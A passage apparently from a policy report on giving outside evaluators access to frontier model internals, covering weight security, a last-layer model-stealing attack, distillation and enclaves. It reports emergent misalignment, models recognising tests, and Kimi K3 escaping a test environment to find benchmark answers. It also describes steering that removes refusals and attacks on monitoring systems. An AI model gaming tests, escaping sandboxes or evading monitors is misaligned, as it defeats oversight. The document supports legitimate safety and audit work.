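| Ultra Long Horizon, private | 20.5 | 13.1 | 7.5 | 60.1 | 72.6 |

Kimi has the highest score on the public programming test, but the closed models are far ahead on both private ones. Amazon wrote the private tests, so they may favour Ergo, but that would not explain why Kimi is so far behind Anthropic's models. Ergo and Kimi both beat GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, on these tests. Six or seven months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the lag on demanding work. The lag behind models that companies use only internally is longer, but outsiders cannot measure it.

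### What a download leaves out

Developers of leading open-weight models publish the weights, but rarely the full training data, the reward models or the *checkpoints* (copies of the weights saved during training). Outsiders therefore can't trace a suspicious behaviour in Kimi back through its training, although its developer, Moonshot, could.

Moonshot says it removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data because it was going to release the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, in the company's own test of exploiting software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained on the uncut data and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3. Independent researchers have only the released model, so they can't compare it with the uncut version to look for what the cuts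 changed inside the network and whether a little fine-tuning would undo it.

Some developers publish nearly everything. EleutherAI, a non-profit, released its Pythia models in 2023 with the training data and 154 checkpoints for each model, and the Allen Institute for AI does much the same with its OLMo series. But the largest Pythia model has 12 billion weights and the largest OLMo 3 model has 32 billion. Researchers therefore have to choose between a modest model with a complete record and a much stronger one with only the weights.

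### Using open models to learn about closed ones

Supporters of open-weight research argue that outsiders can help make closed models safer without access to them, by developing a method on an open model and publishing it for developers to apply to their own models.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's interface to fine-tune GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. The researchers could not inspect GPT-4o's internals to find out why. Other groups reproduced the effect in small open-weight models and studied their activations. OpenAI's own staff used a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o and found features that controlled the behaviour, including one for a "toxic persona".

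Outsiders discovered the problem and helped explain it, but only OpenAI could look for the cause in GPT-4o itself, so readers have to trust its account of what it found.

A developer can reuse a method that was developed on another model, but usually has to rebuild the tool. A probe, for example, is mostly a list of numbers, one for each activation it reads. The tenth activation in Kimi doesn't correspond to the tenth in Claude, so Anthropic would have to collect new examples and train a new probe. It would also have to measure the new probe's error rate, because even if the Kimi probe was 95% accurate, the Claude probe might do much worse. An outside researcher could not do any of this, or check whether Anthropic had done it well.

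The lag is also a problem because models can change a lot in less than six months. For example, when the UK institute asked, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests more than three times as often as Opus 4.5. Anthropic released the two models just over ten weeks apart, according to Epoch AI. Someone who studied an open model equivalent to Opus 4.5 could have badly underestimated test awareness in the model people were using.

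Open models have become better substitutes for closed ones as they have started to misbehave in the same ways. Constantin reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Anyone with enough computing power can put K3 in a similar situation and read its activations while it decides what to do, whereas METR could not even query the main model in the Hugging Face breach. An experiment on K3 could show what such a decision looks like inside one network and which monitors might catch it, but not whether those monitors would have caught OpenAI's agents.

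### The cost of studying a trillion weights

Downloading a frontier-sized model is free, but running it is expensive. A model with a trillion weights takes up 1 TB at one byte per weight. Many accelerators, the chips that run AI models, have 80 GB of memory, so the weights alone would fill 12.5 of them. Accelerators usually come in servers of eight, so a research group would need two servers. Their combined 1.28 TB would leave 280 GB for activations.

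Training all the weights takes about 16 times as much memory. Each weight needs:

- 2 bytes for the weight itself
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight
- 8 bytes for two running averages that the usual training algorithm keeps

A trillion weights therefore need 16 TB, or 200 accelerators, not counting activations. If an accelerator costs $2.50 an hour to rent, 200 of them cost $12,000 a day, while the 16 needed to run the model cost $960 a day.

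The next table applies the same arithmetic to the three new models, assuming that researchers who only want to run a model compress its weights to about half a byte each. The compressed sizes for Kimi and Ergo come from 问舟 (2026), *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, and TrustList's *Ergo launch*.

| Model | Compressed weights | Accelerators to hold them | Memory for full training | Accelerators for full training |
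|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | About 0.5 TB | 7 | 16 TB | 200 |
| Ergo | 0.63 TB | 8 | 17.6 TB | 220 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1.4 TB | 18 | 44.8 TB | 560 |

Using only a small part of their weights at a time doesn't much reduce the memory these models need. Kimi uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token, which makes the calculation faster, but all of them have to be readily accessible because the next token may need a different 104 billion.

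Most white-box methods need much less computing power and memory than full training. To train a probe, researchers run the model only once on each prompt. If they save 8,000 two-byte activations for each of 10,000 prompts, the file is 160 MB, and they can train the probe on a laptop. Changing the activations takes little more memory than running the model. A gradient search over inputs also needs memory for the backward pass, but it doesn't have to store gradients and running averages for a trillion weights, as full training would.

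Researchers can fine-tune a large model with much less memory by using *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For example, a table of 8,000 by 8,000 weights contains 64 million numbers. LoRA might represent the correction as the product of two tables, one 8,000 by 16 and the other 16 by 8,000, which together contain 256,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many. At the same ratio, a trillion-weight model would have 4 billion numbers to train. These would need 64 GB at 16 bytes each, on top of 1 TB for the frozen weights. The total fits on 14 accelerators, instead of the 200 needed to train every weight, although activations would need additional memory.

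These methods make some results less certain. Compression slightly changes the activations, so a finding about the compressed model may not hold exactly for the original. Training a small correction may also fail to bring out an ability that full fine-tuning would. The cost of large models helps explain why so many of the experiments described earlier used small ones, though even the Llama model in AuditBench, with 70 billion weights, fits on a single 80 GB accelerator when stored at one byte per weight.

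### Sharing one machine

The US National Science Foundation funds the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which lets researchers share the cost of running large models. NDIF keeps open-weight models loaded on its own machines and gives researchers free remote access to the models' internals.

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for running experiments remotely on a shared model. A researcher uses the NNsight software library on an ordinary computer to write an experiment, such as "run this prompt, double one activation in layer 40 and return the output". NNsight turns the instructions into a graph of operations and sends it to the NDIF server, which carries out the operations while the model runs and sends back the results. Because the experiment is separate from the running model, many researchers can use the same loaded copy, and a group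 that needs a model for an hour a week no longer has to rent and set up two servers. The same design could work for closed models if their developers agreed.

NDIF's hardware limits what it can offer. The largest language model listed on NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* is Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. NDIF describes its system as one server with eight H200 accelerators and six smaller servers with older chips. Each H200 has 141 GB of memory, so the main server has about 1.13 TB. Llama 3.1 405B fits because it takes up 0.81 TB at two bytes per weight. Ergo would fit in compressed form, but Kimi K3.1 Pro would not. Adding a second server of the same kind would make room for Kimi, and would cost little compared with what developers spend on training.

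### Account bans and safe harbours

Researchers who test closed models have to accept the company's terms of service, which usually forbid the attempts to get around safeguards that jailbreak research requires. In September 2024 OpenAI emailed users who had tried to make its o1 model reveal its hidden reasoning, warning that they could lose access. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator would reproduce frames from well-known films.

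A company has good reason to watch for this behaviour, because a researcher's prompts can look exactly like an attacker's. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study, lists jailbreaks and stolen login details among the main risks of outside testing. It also describes how developers restrict access because of security concerns, leaving evaluators without the information they need.

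Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow rules on reporting what they find. Several companies already made similar promises to people who look for conventional security flaws. Under a *technical safe harbour*, the company also agrees not to suspend these researchers' accounts. It could let universities or another independent body approve researchers in advance, or offer a fair appeal to those it bans. More than 100 people signed an open letter supporting the proposals.

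The technical safe harbour is probably the more useful of the two for everyday research, since a company can close an account in seconds and rarely needs to sue. It is also harder to run, because attackers would claim to be researchers, and a company can't wait for an appeal before it stops someone who seems to be building a weapon. Advance approval would avoid much of this problem, but it would favour people at well-known institutions, even though some of the best jailbreaks have come from amateurs.

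Changes to the law could only partly help independent researchers. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the ban on bypassing digital locks. With the exemption, a company could still have closed a researcher's account for breaking its terms. A safe harbour would protect a researcher who finds a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.2, but it would not let them see the activations that explain why the jailbreak works.

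## How protecting weights affects who can use them

A developer that gives outsiders access to a model's internals risks letting someone steal the weights. Customers have already lost some functions because of concern about theft. In 2024, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after researchers extracted part of a model through them. It is less clear that security explains why outside evaluators so rarely see activations. The best-known guidelines for protecting weights would keep outsiders away from the files, but they also describe ways to study a model without being able to copy it.

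### What a thief would gain

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites estimated training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who stole the weights would avoid that expense. They would need computers to run the model, and RAND estimated that running it would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. They would also need to know the model's architecture (how its layers fit together), but might be able to infer it from the weights. The developer could not monitor the stolen copy or switch it off.

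Weights are easier to guard than a developer's other secrets because nobody can memorise a terabyte of numbers, whereas an engineer can remember a design and describe it to a new employer. Few engineers need to read the weights, though many need to know the design. Most work with a model can be done without seeing the weights, so a company can put an interface between its staff and the files.

### RAND's five security levels

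RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribing employees. It then defined five security levels, each based on the most capable attackers that a system at that level could probably stop. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of RAND's requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login and a record of who had access |
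| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, with a log of every sensitive use |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Weights in a few central places, which staff reach only through interfaces that make copying difficult |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups, in most of their standard operations | Hardware that limits outgoing data, and no phones or laptops nearby |
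| SL5 | The most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network for weights that are not serving customers |

RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first version of detailed requirements for that level, based on the view that developers need standards that account for productivity.

The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for access because SL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders. These include disgruntled employees, and the same measures help against hackers who take over an employee's account. RAND advises companies to cut the number of people who can reach the weights, and for SL3 it suggests these maximums:

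- 100 people who can run any code they like on the weights, with a limit on how much data they can take out
- 50 people who can work with the weights directly on an isolated network
- 20 people who can make copies

Staff would have to renew their permissions periodically, and at least two people would have to approve any change to sensitive code. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company limits access to a few dozen people or fewer, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND argues that better interfaces ease the trade-off between security and access, because a person who cannot copy the weights poses less of a risk.

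Developers rarely describe their security in terms of RAND's security levels (SLs). In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. The speaker said nobody had stated this publicly, so it is an informed guess.

Anthropic uses its own scale. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published when Claude Opus 4 was released, describes more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Two people had to authorise access to the weights, and the company had begun to limit the data leaving the systems that held them. These attackers resemble the criminal groups in SL3, but that does not show that Anthropic met all of RAND's requirements for that level.

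A company may also have to improve its defences just to stay at the same security level. In 2024, RAND ranked attackers by their resources and skills. Since then, AI models have broken into the UK institute's hardest simulated network, though the network had no active defenders. A small group with such a model might now manage attacks that RAND expected only from a much larger group.

### What SL3 would mean for people who study models

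At SL3, even authorised researchers could not read the weights directly. RAND notes that popular interpretability software breaks this rule because it gives the user all of the weights. A company moving to SL3 would therefore have to replace or adapt some of the tools its own safety staff use.

RAND suggests three ways for staff to keep working. One is to let them call a set of approved functions. For example, a researcher could send in an input and receive the output of the final layer, then send back a gradient and receive the gradient for the input. That would be enough for the gradient searches described earlier but would not return activations from the middle of the network, which probes usually need. The security team would also have to check each function carefully, because a researcher could copy the whole model by repeatedly calling a seemingly harmless function that returned one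 weight at a time.

Researchers who need more freedom could run any code inside a secure system that limits how much data leaves it. Working in a room with no outside connections would give them the most freedom, but this is expensive and hard to offer to many people.

These options are for a company's own staff. RAND says no third-party service should have access to the weights at SL3, and at SL4 it calls for a clear policy that third parties never access the weights or the protected system around them. An outside auditor could not hold a copy under that rule. The auditor might still get de facto white-box access by sending requests to an interface without entering the system. But RAND's interface for SL4 would run on specialised hardware and accept only simple requests for outputs and, if necessary, training, so the company would have to deliberately add support for probes and changes to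 activations.

Monitoring creates another problem for auditors. At SL3, RAND wants companies to block jailbreaks, questions about dangerous subjects and unusually large numbers of queries, and to offer no separate interface that avoids these checks. An auditor may need to use all three kinds of blocked activity to test safeguards. The European Commission's power to switch off a developer's logs also conflicts with RAND's advice, because even SL2 requires a log of every sensitive use. A developer can make exceptions for auditors, but someone who steals an auditor's login could use them too.

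### How much data an auditor needs to take out

Limits on outgoing data rely on weights taking up far more space than text. RAND's example is a limit of 1 GB a month for an approved researcher. Whether an auditor could work within such a limit depends on what data the audit needs to take out of the system.

Suppose a model has 100 layers, each producing 16,384 activations per token, and stores each activation in two bytes. Processing one token then produces about 3.3 MB of activations (16,384 × 100 × 2 bytes). If the model's weights take up 1 TB, the activations for about 305,000 tokens take up as much space as the weights. That is roughly two or three novels of text, and an audit can easily involve more.

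| What leaves the system | Size per token | Tokens within 1 GB a month |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 3.3 MB | About 305 |
| Activations from one layer | 33 KB | About 30,500 |
| One probe score | 2 bytes | 500 million |

An auditor who exported every activation would reach the monthly export limit after about 230 words of text. The auditor could instead train a probe inside the system and export only its scores or the probe itself, which would be about 33 KB. The limit therefore hinders exploratory research, where nobody knows yet which activations matter, much more than it hinders planned tests.

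A cap on outgoing data also reduces the danger, raised by Casper and colleagues, that someone could reconstruct weights from activations. In this model, a table connecting two layers of equal width would hold 16,384 × 16,384 weights, or about 268 million. A thief would need at least that many output numbers to solve for the weights. If each weight and each output number takes two bytes, reconstructing the table this way requires at least as much outgoing data as copying it. The system can enforce the cap without interpreting the data.

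But the cap has to be well below the size of the model. RAND warns that a thief could copy each weight at four bits of precision and still have a model that works reasonably well. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, a 1 TB model shrinks to 250 GB. RAND would give the monthly quota to perhaps 50 accounts, so an attacker who controlled all of them could copy out 250 GB in five months. RAND recommends assuming that a model's effective size is at most a tenth of its actual size.

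SL4 would limit the total data leaving the protected system, including answers to customers. RAND's example limit is 5% of the size of the weights per year, which for this model is 50 GB, or about 1.6 KB per second. At four bytes per token, one protected system could send about 400 tokens per second, and a popular service might well need more. RAND says the right threshold needs further research. Its experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use.

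### How a security finding changed public interfaces

The clearest case of security reducing outside access is the response to an attack described in the previous section. Carlini and colleagues used the scores from a model's last layer to find its *width*, the number of activations that enter that layer.

This example uses a model with a width of two and a vocabulary of five tokens. The user never sees its last two activations, a and b. The table shows how the last layer calculates each score and the results for three prompts.

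| Token | Score | Prompt 1 (a = 1, b = 1) | Prompt 2 (a = 2, b = 1) | Prompt 3 (a = 1, b = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | a | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | b | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2a + b | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| D | a − b | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| E | 3a + 2b | 5 | 8 | 7 |

Every score for prompt 3 equals three times the score for prompt 1 minus the score for prompt 2. For token E, 3 × 5 − 8 = 7. Each list contains five scores but depends on only two numbers, so any three lists are *linearly dependent*, meaning at least one is a combination of the others. If the model had a width of three, the third list usually wouldn't be a combination of the first two, so comparing lists reveals the width.

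Carlini and colleagues found the exact widths of five OpenAI models, including ada (1,024) and babbage (2,048). OpenAI confirmed the results and asked the researchers not to publish the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5. The researchers also extracted the whole last layer of two small models, and estimated that doing the same for a version of GPT-3.5 would cost as little as $2,000.

The last layer is a small part of a large model. In the largest LLaMA model, it contains about 262 million of the 65 billion weights (a width of 8,192 times a vocabulary of 32,000), or 0.4%. The layers beneath it are much better protected, because they include steps that break the simple pattern in the table. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) found that outputs can sometimes also reveal a narrow layer just below the last one, which is still far from a copy of the model. Carlini and colleagues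 saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer.

The companies restricted their interfaces anyway. OpenAI's interface had returned the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose, a feature called *logit bias*. Outsiders could combine the two features to learn the scores of tokens that the interface normally hid. The researchers warned the affected companies in December 2023, according to their web page on the attack, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Google limited the combined use of the two features first, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

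After the change, a developer wrote in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, that they could no longer use logit_bias to track the probabilities of particular tokens. A contributor to another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, pointed out that the interface now returned 20 probabilities instead of five. OpenAI had therefore removed a risky combination of features while giving customers more of the ordinary probability data.

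Outside auditors also lost a way to check whether a model had changed, because a defence that hides the pattern in its scores from thieves hides it from auditors too. In *Logits of API Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) reported discovering the same leak and argued that it could make companies more accountable, because the pattern works like a fingerprint. In the example above, the score for C always equals twice the score for A plus the score for B. If new answers broke that rule, an outsider would know that the company had changed the last layer, even if it had not announced an update. The check would miss a change that left the last layer alone, but it would partly help auditors, who otherwise cannot be sure which model is behind an interface.

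Later restrictions, such as the lack of token probabilities for OpenAI's reasoning models, are harder to explain. Microsoft, which sells access to these models, also lists logit bias as unsupported. A forum post titled *GPT-5.1/5.2* reports that those two models return probabilities when the customer turns reasoning off. Neither source gives a reason for the restrictions, so the cause could be security, engineering or both.

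### Hidden reasoning and distillation

A company can also lose much of a model's value even if its weights stay secure. In *distillation*, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs. The new model has different weights but acquires some of the stronger model's abilities. Distillation is common, and an ordinary customer account can be enough, although the leading companies' terms forbid using it to build competing models.

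A chain of thought is particularly useful for training a rival model. If a model answers a hard mathematics problem with "42", a rival gets one number to train on. If the model also shows 2,000 words of working, the rival can train its own model to imitate each step.

When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it wrote in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* that it had decided to hide the model's chain of thought after considering user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the model's reasoning. Monitoring is a safety argument. A company can learn more from a chain of thought that it has not trained to look acceptable, but it may not want customers to read the unfiltered text. Fear of distillation fits under "competitive advantage", though OpenAI's explanation does not show how much it mattered.

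Hurel and colleagues recount the best-known accusation, made in 2025, when OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used large-scale automated queries to distil OpenAI's models. OpenAI had already announced in September 2024 that it would hide its models' reasoning, but the accusation gave it and its competitors another reason to keep reasoning hidden. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of "industrial-scale" distillation. Microsoft warns customers in its documentation that trying to extract raw reasoning may lead to suspension.

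Companies have been more willing to show raw reasoning to chosen evaluators, such as METR and the UK institute. This makes sense if distillation is the main concern, because a rival needs many examples to copy a model this way, and a company can hold a named evaluator to a contract. Limits on access to raw reasoning affect independent researchers most, because companies treat them like any other customer.

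### Rating the risks of outside access

In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues published a report on which kinds of outside access create which risks. They led a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, that consulted 39 experts, some of them from frontier developers. They say the report does not necessarily represent the views of Google, which funded the work.

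They list seven security risks and rate how much each type of access contributes to them. "High" means an attack would be significantly harder without that access. "Medium" means the access helps but isn't the main route, and "low" means its contribution is limited or indirect. The table shows five of the eight types of access they rated, with a dash where they gave no rating.

| Risk | Sending queries | Reading internals | Changing internals | Training data | Computing infrastructure |
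|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium | – | Medium |
| Learning enough to build a similar model | Low | Medium | – | High | Low |
| Tampering with the model | – | – | High | Medium | Medium |
| Getting round safeguards | High | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Stolen login details | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
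| Access that continues after it should have ended | Medium | – | High | – | High |

The ability to change a model's internals ranks as the most dangerous kind of access overall. Someone who can fine-tune the version that customers use might harm all of them, for example by planting a backdoor, which is impossible with read-only access. A developer can avoid much of this risk by hosting a separate copy for the evaluator on its own machines and deleting it afterwards.

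The ratings are less helpful for deciding whether to show an auditor activations, because Hurel and colleagues put activations and weights in the same category, "reading internals", and rate its contribution to theft as high. An auditor who can read the weights can copy the model at once, which isn't possible with a few probe scores. The matrix would be more useful to developers if it rated activations and weights separately.

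The ratings also overstate some of the added risk. Query access is rated high-risk because it can be used to get round safeguards, but giving an evaluator query access to a released model adds almost no risk, since millions of customers already have it. The rating matters more before release, or when the evaluator receives a version with weaker safeguards.

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and few of their examples involve evaluators. To illustrate how someone might learn enough to build a similar model, they cite a former Google employee whom US prosecutors accused of stealing information about the company's AI data centres. Their example of accidental exposure, the LLaMA leak, is more relevant because Meta had sent the files to approved researchers. The leak is a strong argument against distributing copies, but it provides little evidence about access through an interface.

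Charnock and colleagues also note that evaluators could leak what they learn, a risk that better interfaces would not remove. An evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another, and information about how a company's safety filters fail could help attackers if it leaked. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely.

Hurel and colleagues suggest technical, procedural and contractual controls for each risk. To guard against theft, a developer could provide a working environment that doesn't allow files to be exported, while both the developer and the evaluator keep records of each session and screen the people involved. The contract could forbid the evaluator from collecting outputs for distillation and require it to destroy data afterwards. Logins could expire automatically so that access doesn't last too long. The developer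 would be responsible for the technical controls, and both sides would share responsibility for most of the others.

They conclude that controls on outside access should match the risk, and reject a blanket restriction. Google's funding does not seem to have led them to argue for secrecy. However, they expressly avoid defining how much access is enough, and a firm answer could oblige Google and other developers to open their models further.

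### The incidents of autumn 2026

Neither of two widely reported security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026 is known to have exposed weights. On October 9, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

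The same month, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) also reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's programme for reporting security flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

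Neither case involved an evaluator misusing access to a model. If the accusation against the engineer is true, the recorder could have captured valuable conversations, but a cap on outgoing data would have made no difference. At Anthropic, the weak point was a supplier's software. From SL3 upwards, RAND would require suppliers with access to sensitive material to be as secure as the company itself.

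The Anthropic intrusion is consistent with the idea that a company can separate its weights from its ordinary office systems. It is weak evidence that the weights were safe, because an attacker trying to steal them might have spent months on it. Companies could reasonably respond to both incidents by checking staff and suppliers more carefully. To use the incidents as a reason to withhold activations from auditors, they would also have to explain how an auditor's access could lead to a similar breach.

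### Whether security narrows or widens access

Security measures have reduced customers' access in at least one documented case, when restrictions followed the warning from Carlini and colleagues. The evidence about evaluators is more general. Hurel and colleagues report that developers restrict access because of security concerns, and cite a 2025 British government paper that also attributes the restrictions to commercial sensitivity and the lack of established ways to share information. Outsiders usually have to guess how much each reason mattered in a particular audit.

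Companies accept some security risks when they want an evaluator's help. METR tested the "railfree" GPT-5.6 Sol and attacked Anthropic's monitoring system, and a leak from either project could have helped an attacker. Sharing activations could be harder, because a company might first have to build a suitable interface.

RAND's limits on staff access suggest how better security could let more people study a model. They allow more people access when each person can take less away. Only 20 people may copy the weights, but 50 may work with them on an isolated network, and 100 may run code on them under a cap on outgoing data. The public may send queries. Without interfaces that limit what people can take, a developer that wants to give an auditor deep access has little choice but to hand over the weights or let the auditor into its systems.

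A company that adopted these rules would probably reduce access at first, even for its own researchers, because some of their existing tools would stop working. It could later admit more people through the new interfaces, but RAND's levels don't require it to include outsiders. A company at SL3 should already have a way for its own staff to study a model without copying it. If it refused to let an auditor use the same interface under the same limits, the risk of weight theft would be a weak explanation. Cost, competition or concern about what outsiders might find would be more likely reasons.

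## Ways to give internal access without handing over the weights

Since at least 2022, researchers have been designing interfaces that give outsiders access to a model's internals without handing over its weights. Some add a few functions to an ordinary interface. Others use *secure enclaves*, processors that hide what they are computing even from the machine's owner. Most of the components of these designs now work on open-weight models. Outsiders have tried a few of them on closed models, but no published test appears to have given an outside evaluator the activations of a closed frontier model.

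| Design | What the evaluator submits | Where it runs | What comes back | What could leak | Outside use on closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research interface | Prompts, training examples, settings | Developer's servers | Answers, token probabilities, a fine-tuned model to query | Details of the architecture | Some functions, which companies sell to customers |
| Activation and steering interface | Prompts, with instructions to read or change activations | Developer's servers | Activations, or answers after the change | Weights, if the output is unlimited | None published |
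| Work on the premises | Any code the developer permits | Developer's machines | Whatever the developer clears | What the visitor remembers | Tests of monitoring systems |
| Secure enclave | Encrypted tests and agreed code | A sealed processor | Agreed results | Secrets in the results, or through hardware flaws | One small Google model, with prompts only |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Test inputs | Developer's machines | An answer and a proof of how the model produced it | The tests, because the developer sees them | None published |

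### Research interfaces

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, pointed out that a model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that people can use. Under *structured access*, the developer keeps the file and lets people use the tool through an interface that allows some operations and blocks others. Releasing part of the file works badly. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published it without the last piece of code it needed to generate text. The chatbot didn't work as released, but users who found a substitute for the code online had full use of it. Shevlane suggested letting academics run interpretability tests on a private model through a structured access interface.

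In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager reviewed published AI research and interviewed researchers to find out which functions researchers need. Some interviewees had dropped projects on behaviours that only the most capable models show, because they could not get enough access to those models. Others could run their experiments but knew too little about a model's architecture or training to explain the results. Most evaluations at the time needed only prompting a model and reading its answers, preferably after fine-tuning it. Interpretability research often required reading and changing the model's internals.

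Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a special research interface with these functions:

- clear information about which model the researcher is using, its size and its training
- scores for possible next tokens, and control over how the model picks one
- versions that stay available after newer models come out
- fine-tuning, with details of the procedure
- *model families*, which are sets of related models that differ in one respect, such as size or the amount of fine-tuning

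A model family lets a researcher isolate what causes a behavior. If a model deceives users after a round of fine-tuning and an otherwise identical version without that round does not, the fine-tuning is the most likely cause.

Activations are missing from this core list, although many of the interpretability projects that Bucknall and Trager reviewed depended on them. The omission made sense in 2023, when few evaluations used activations. Bucknall and Trager expected access to internals to become more important if interpretability produced reliable tests. The tests are still unreliable, but auditors now have a reason to want activations anyway, because models can recognise an evaluation without saying so.

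### Reading and steering through an interface

The National Deep Inference Fabric already lets researchers send instructions to open-weight models on someone else's machines. A newer tool, *vLLM-Lens*, adds probes, steering and activation oracles to vLLM, a popular program for running language models. It works on models spread across many accelerators. In its developers' tests on a single accelerator, it ran 8 to 44 times as fast as the alternatives, though it is less flexible than some older tools. Frontier developers would have to adapt such a tool to their own software, but they have presumably built something similar for their interpretability staff.

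A developer could also let outside evaluators steer a model by choosing from directions the developer has already found, like those Anthropic used to suppress test awareness in Mythos Preview. The evaluator would send a prompt and a setting, such as "suppress test awareness at strength 0.1", and receive only the model's answer. This could leak little about the weights, but the evaluator would have to trust that the direction represents what the developer says it does. The evaluator could partly check this by running the same prompts with unrelated directions and at several strengths.

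An evaluator who could submit any direction would not be limited to those the developer chose. But users could also submit directions that make the model stop refusing dangerous requests, so a developer would probably limit this access to vetted users. The evaluator would also need to find a direction, either by receiving activations or by running code next to the model.

In May 2026, Apollo Research and AVERI recommended that if a developer suppresses test awareness in its own safety tests, it should offer outside evaluators a steering interface. Their other two recommendations, described earlier, are parity with in-house evaluators as a general rule and a minimum standard of access that includes activations.

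Parity alone would give developers a reason not to look inside their models, since a company that never used steering would not have to offer it to outsiders. The minimum standard partly fixes this problem. It is also demanding. Apollo wants evaluators to receive activations by default whenever there is reasonable suspicion of sandbagging or test awareness, even if the model rarely mentions being tested, and almost any recent frontier model would meet that condition.

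*Model access for third-parties* gives a broader reason for parity. If outsiders could use the same models as a lab's employees, they could direct large amounts of AI labour at safety work. That argument is mainly for letting outsiders use the strongest models, which doesn't require showing them the activations.

### Working on the developer's premises

An evaluator who visits the company can explore more freely than one who uses an interface with fixed functions. The developer can provide an isolated computer and let the visitor write new code in response to each result. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries use for such visits, including escorts, personnel screening and a ban on wireless connections for visitors' devices. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement.

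The visits by METR and Redwood Research described earlier show that AI companies can host outsiders, but the published accounts do not describe work on activations. Being on site does not guarantee useful access either, since the investigators of the Hugging Face breach could not query the main model.

The visitor works on a machine the developer controls, so the developer can record the tests and could substitute a different model. The visitor may also remember trade secrets after leaving. To limit what people see, Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share. *Auditor in a box* proposes doing this with an open-source language model inside an enclave, so that both sides can verify which model processed the material. They would still have to trust the model's judgement. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, was sometimes too lenient when analysing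 the Hugging Face transcripts.

### How a secure enclave works

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer might train its next model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside evaluation needs to protect both sides. An enclave is meant to do this by running the evaluator's tests on the developer's model inside a machine whose contents neither side can read.

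*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how a chip secures an enclave. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to produce a private key for signing messages. When an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with it, so someone who inspects the memory from outside sees only scrambled data. The chip destroys the temporary key when the enclave stops.

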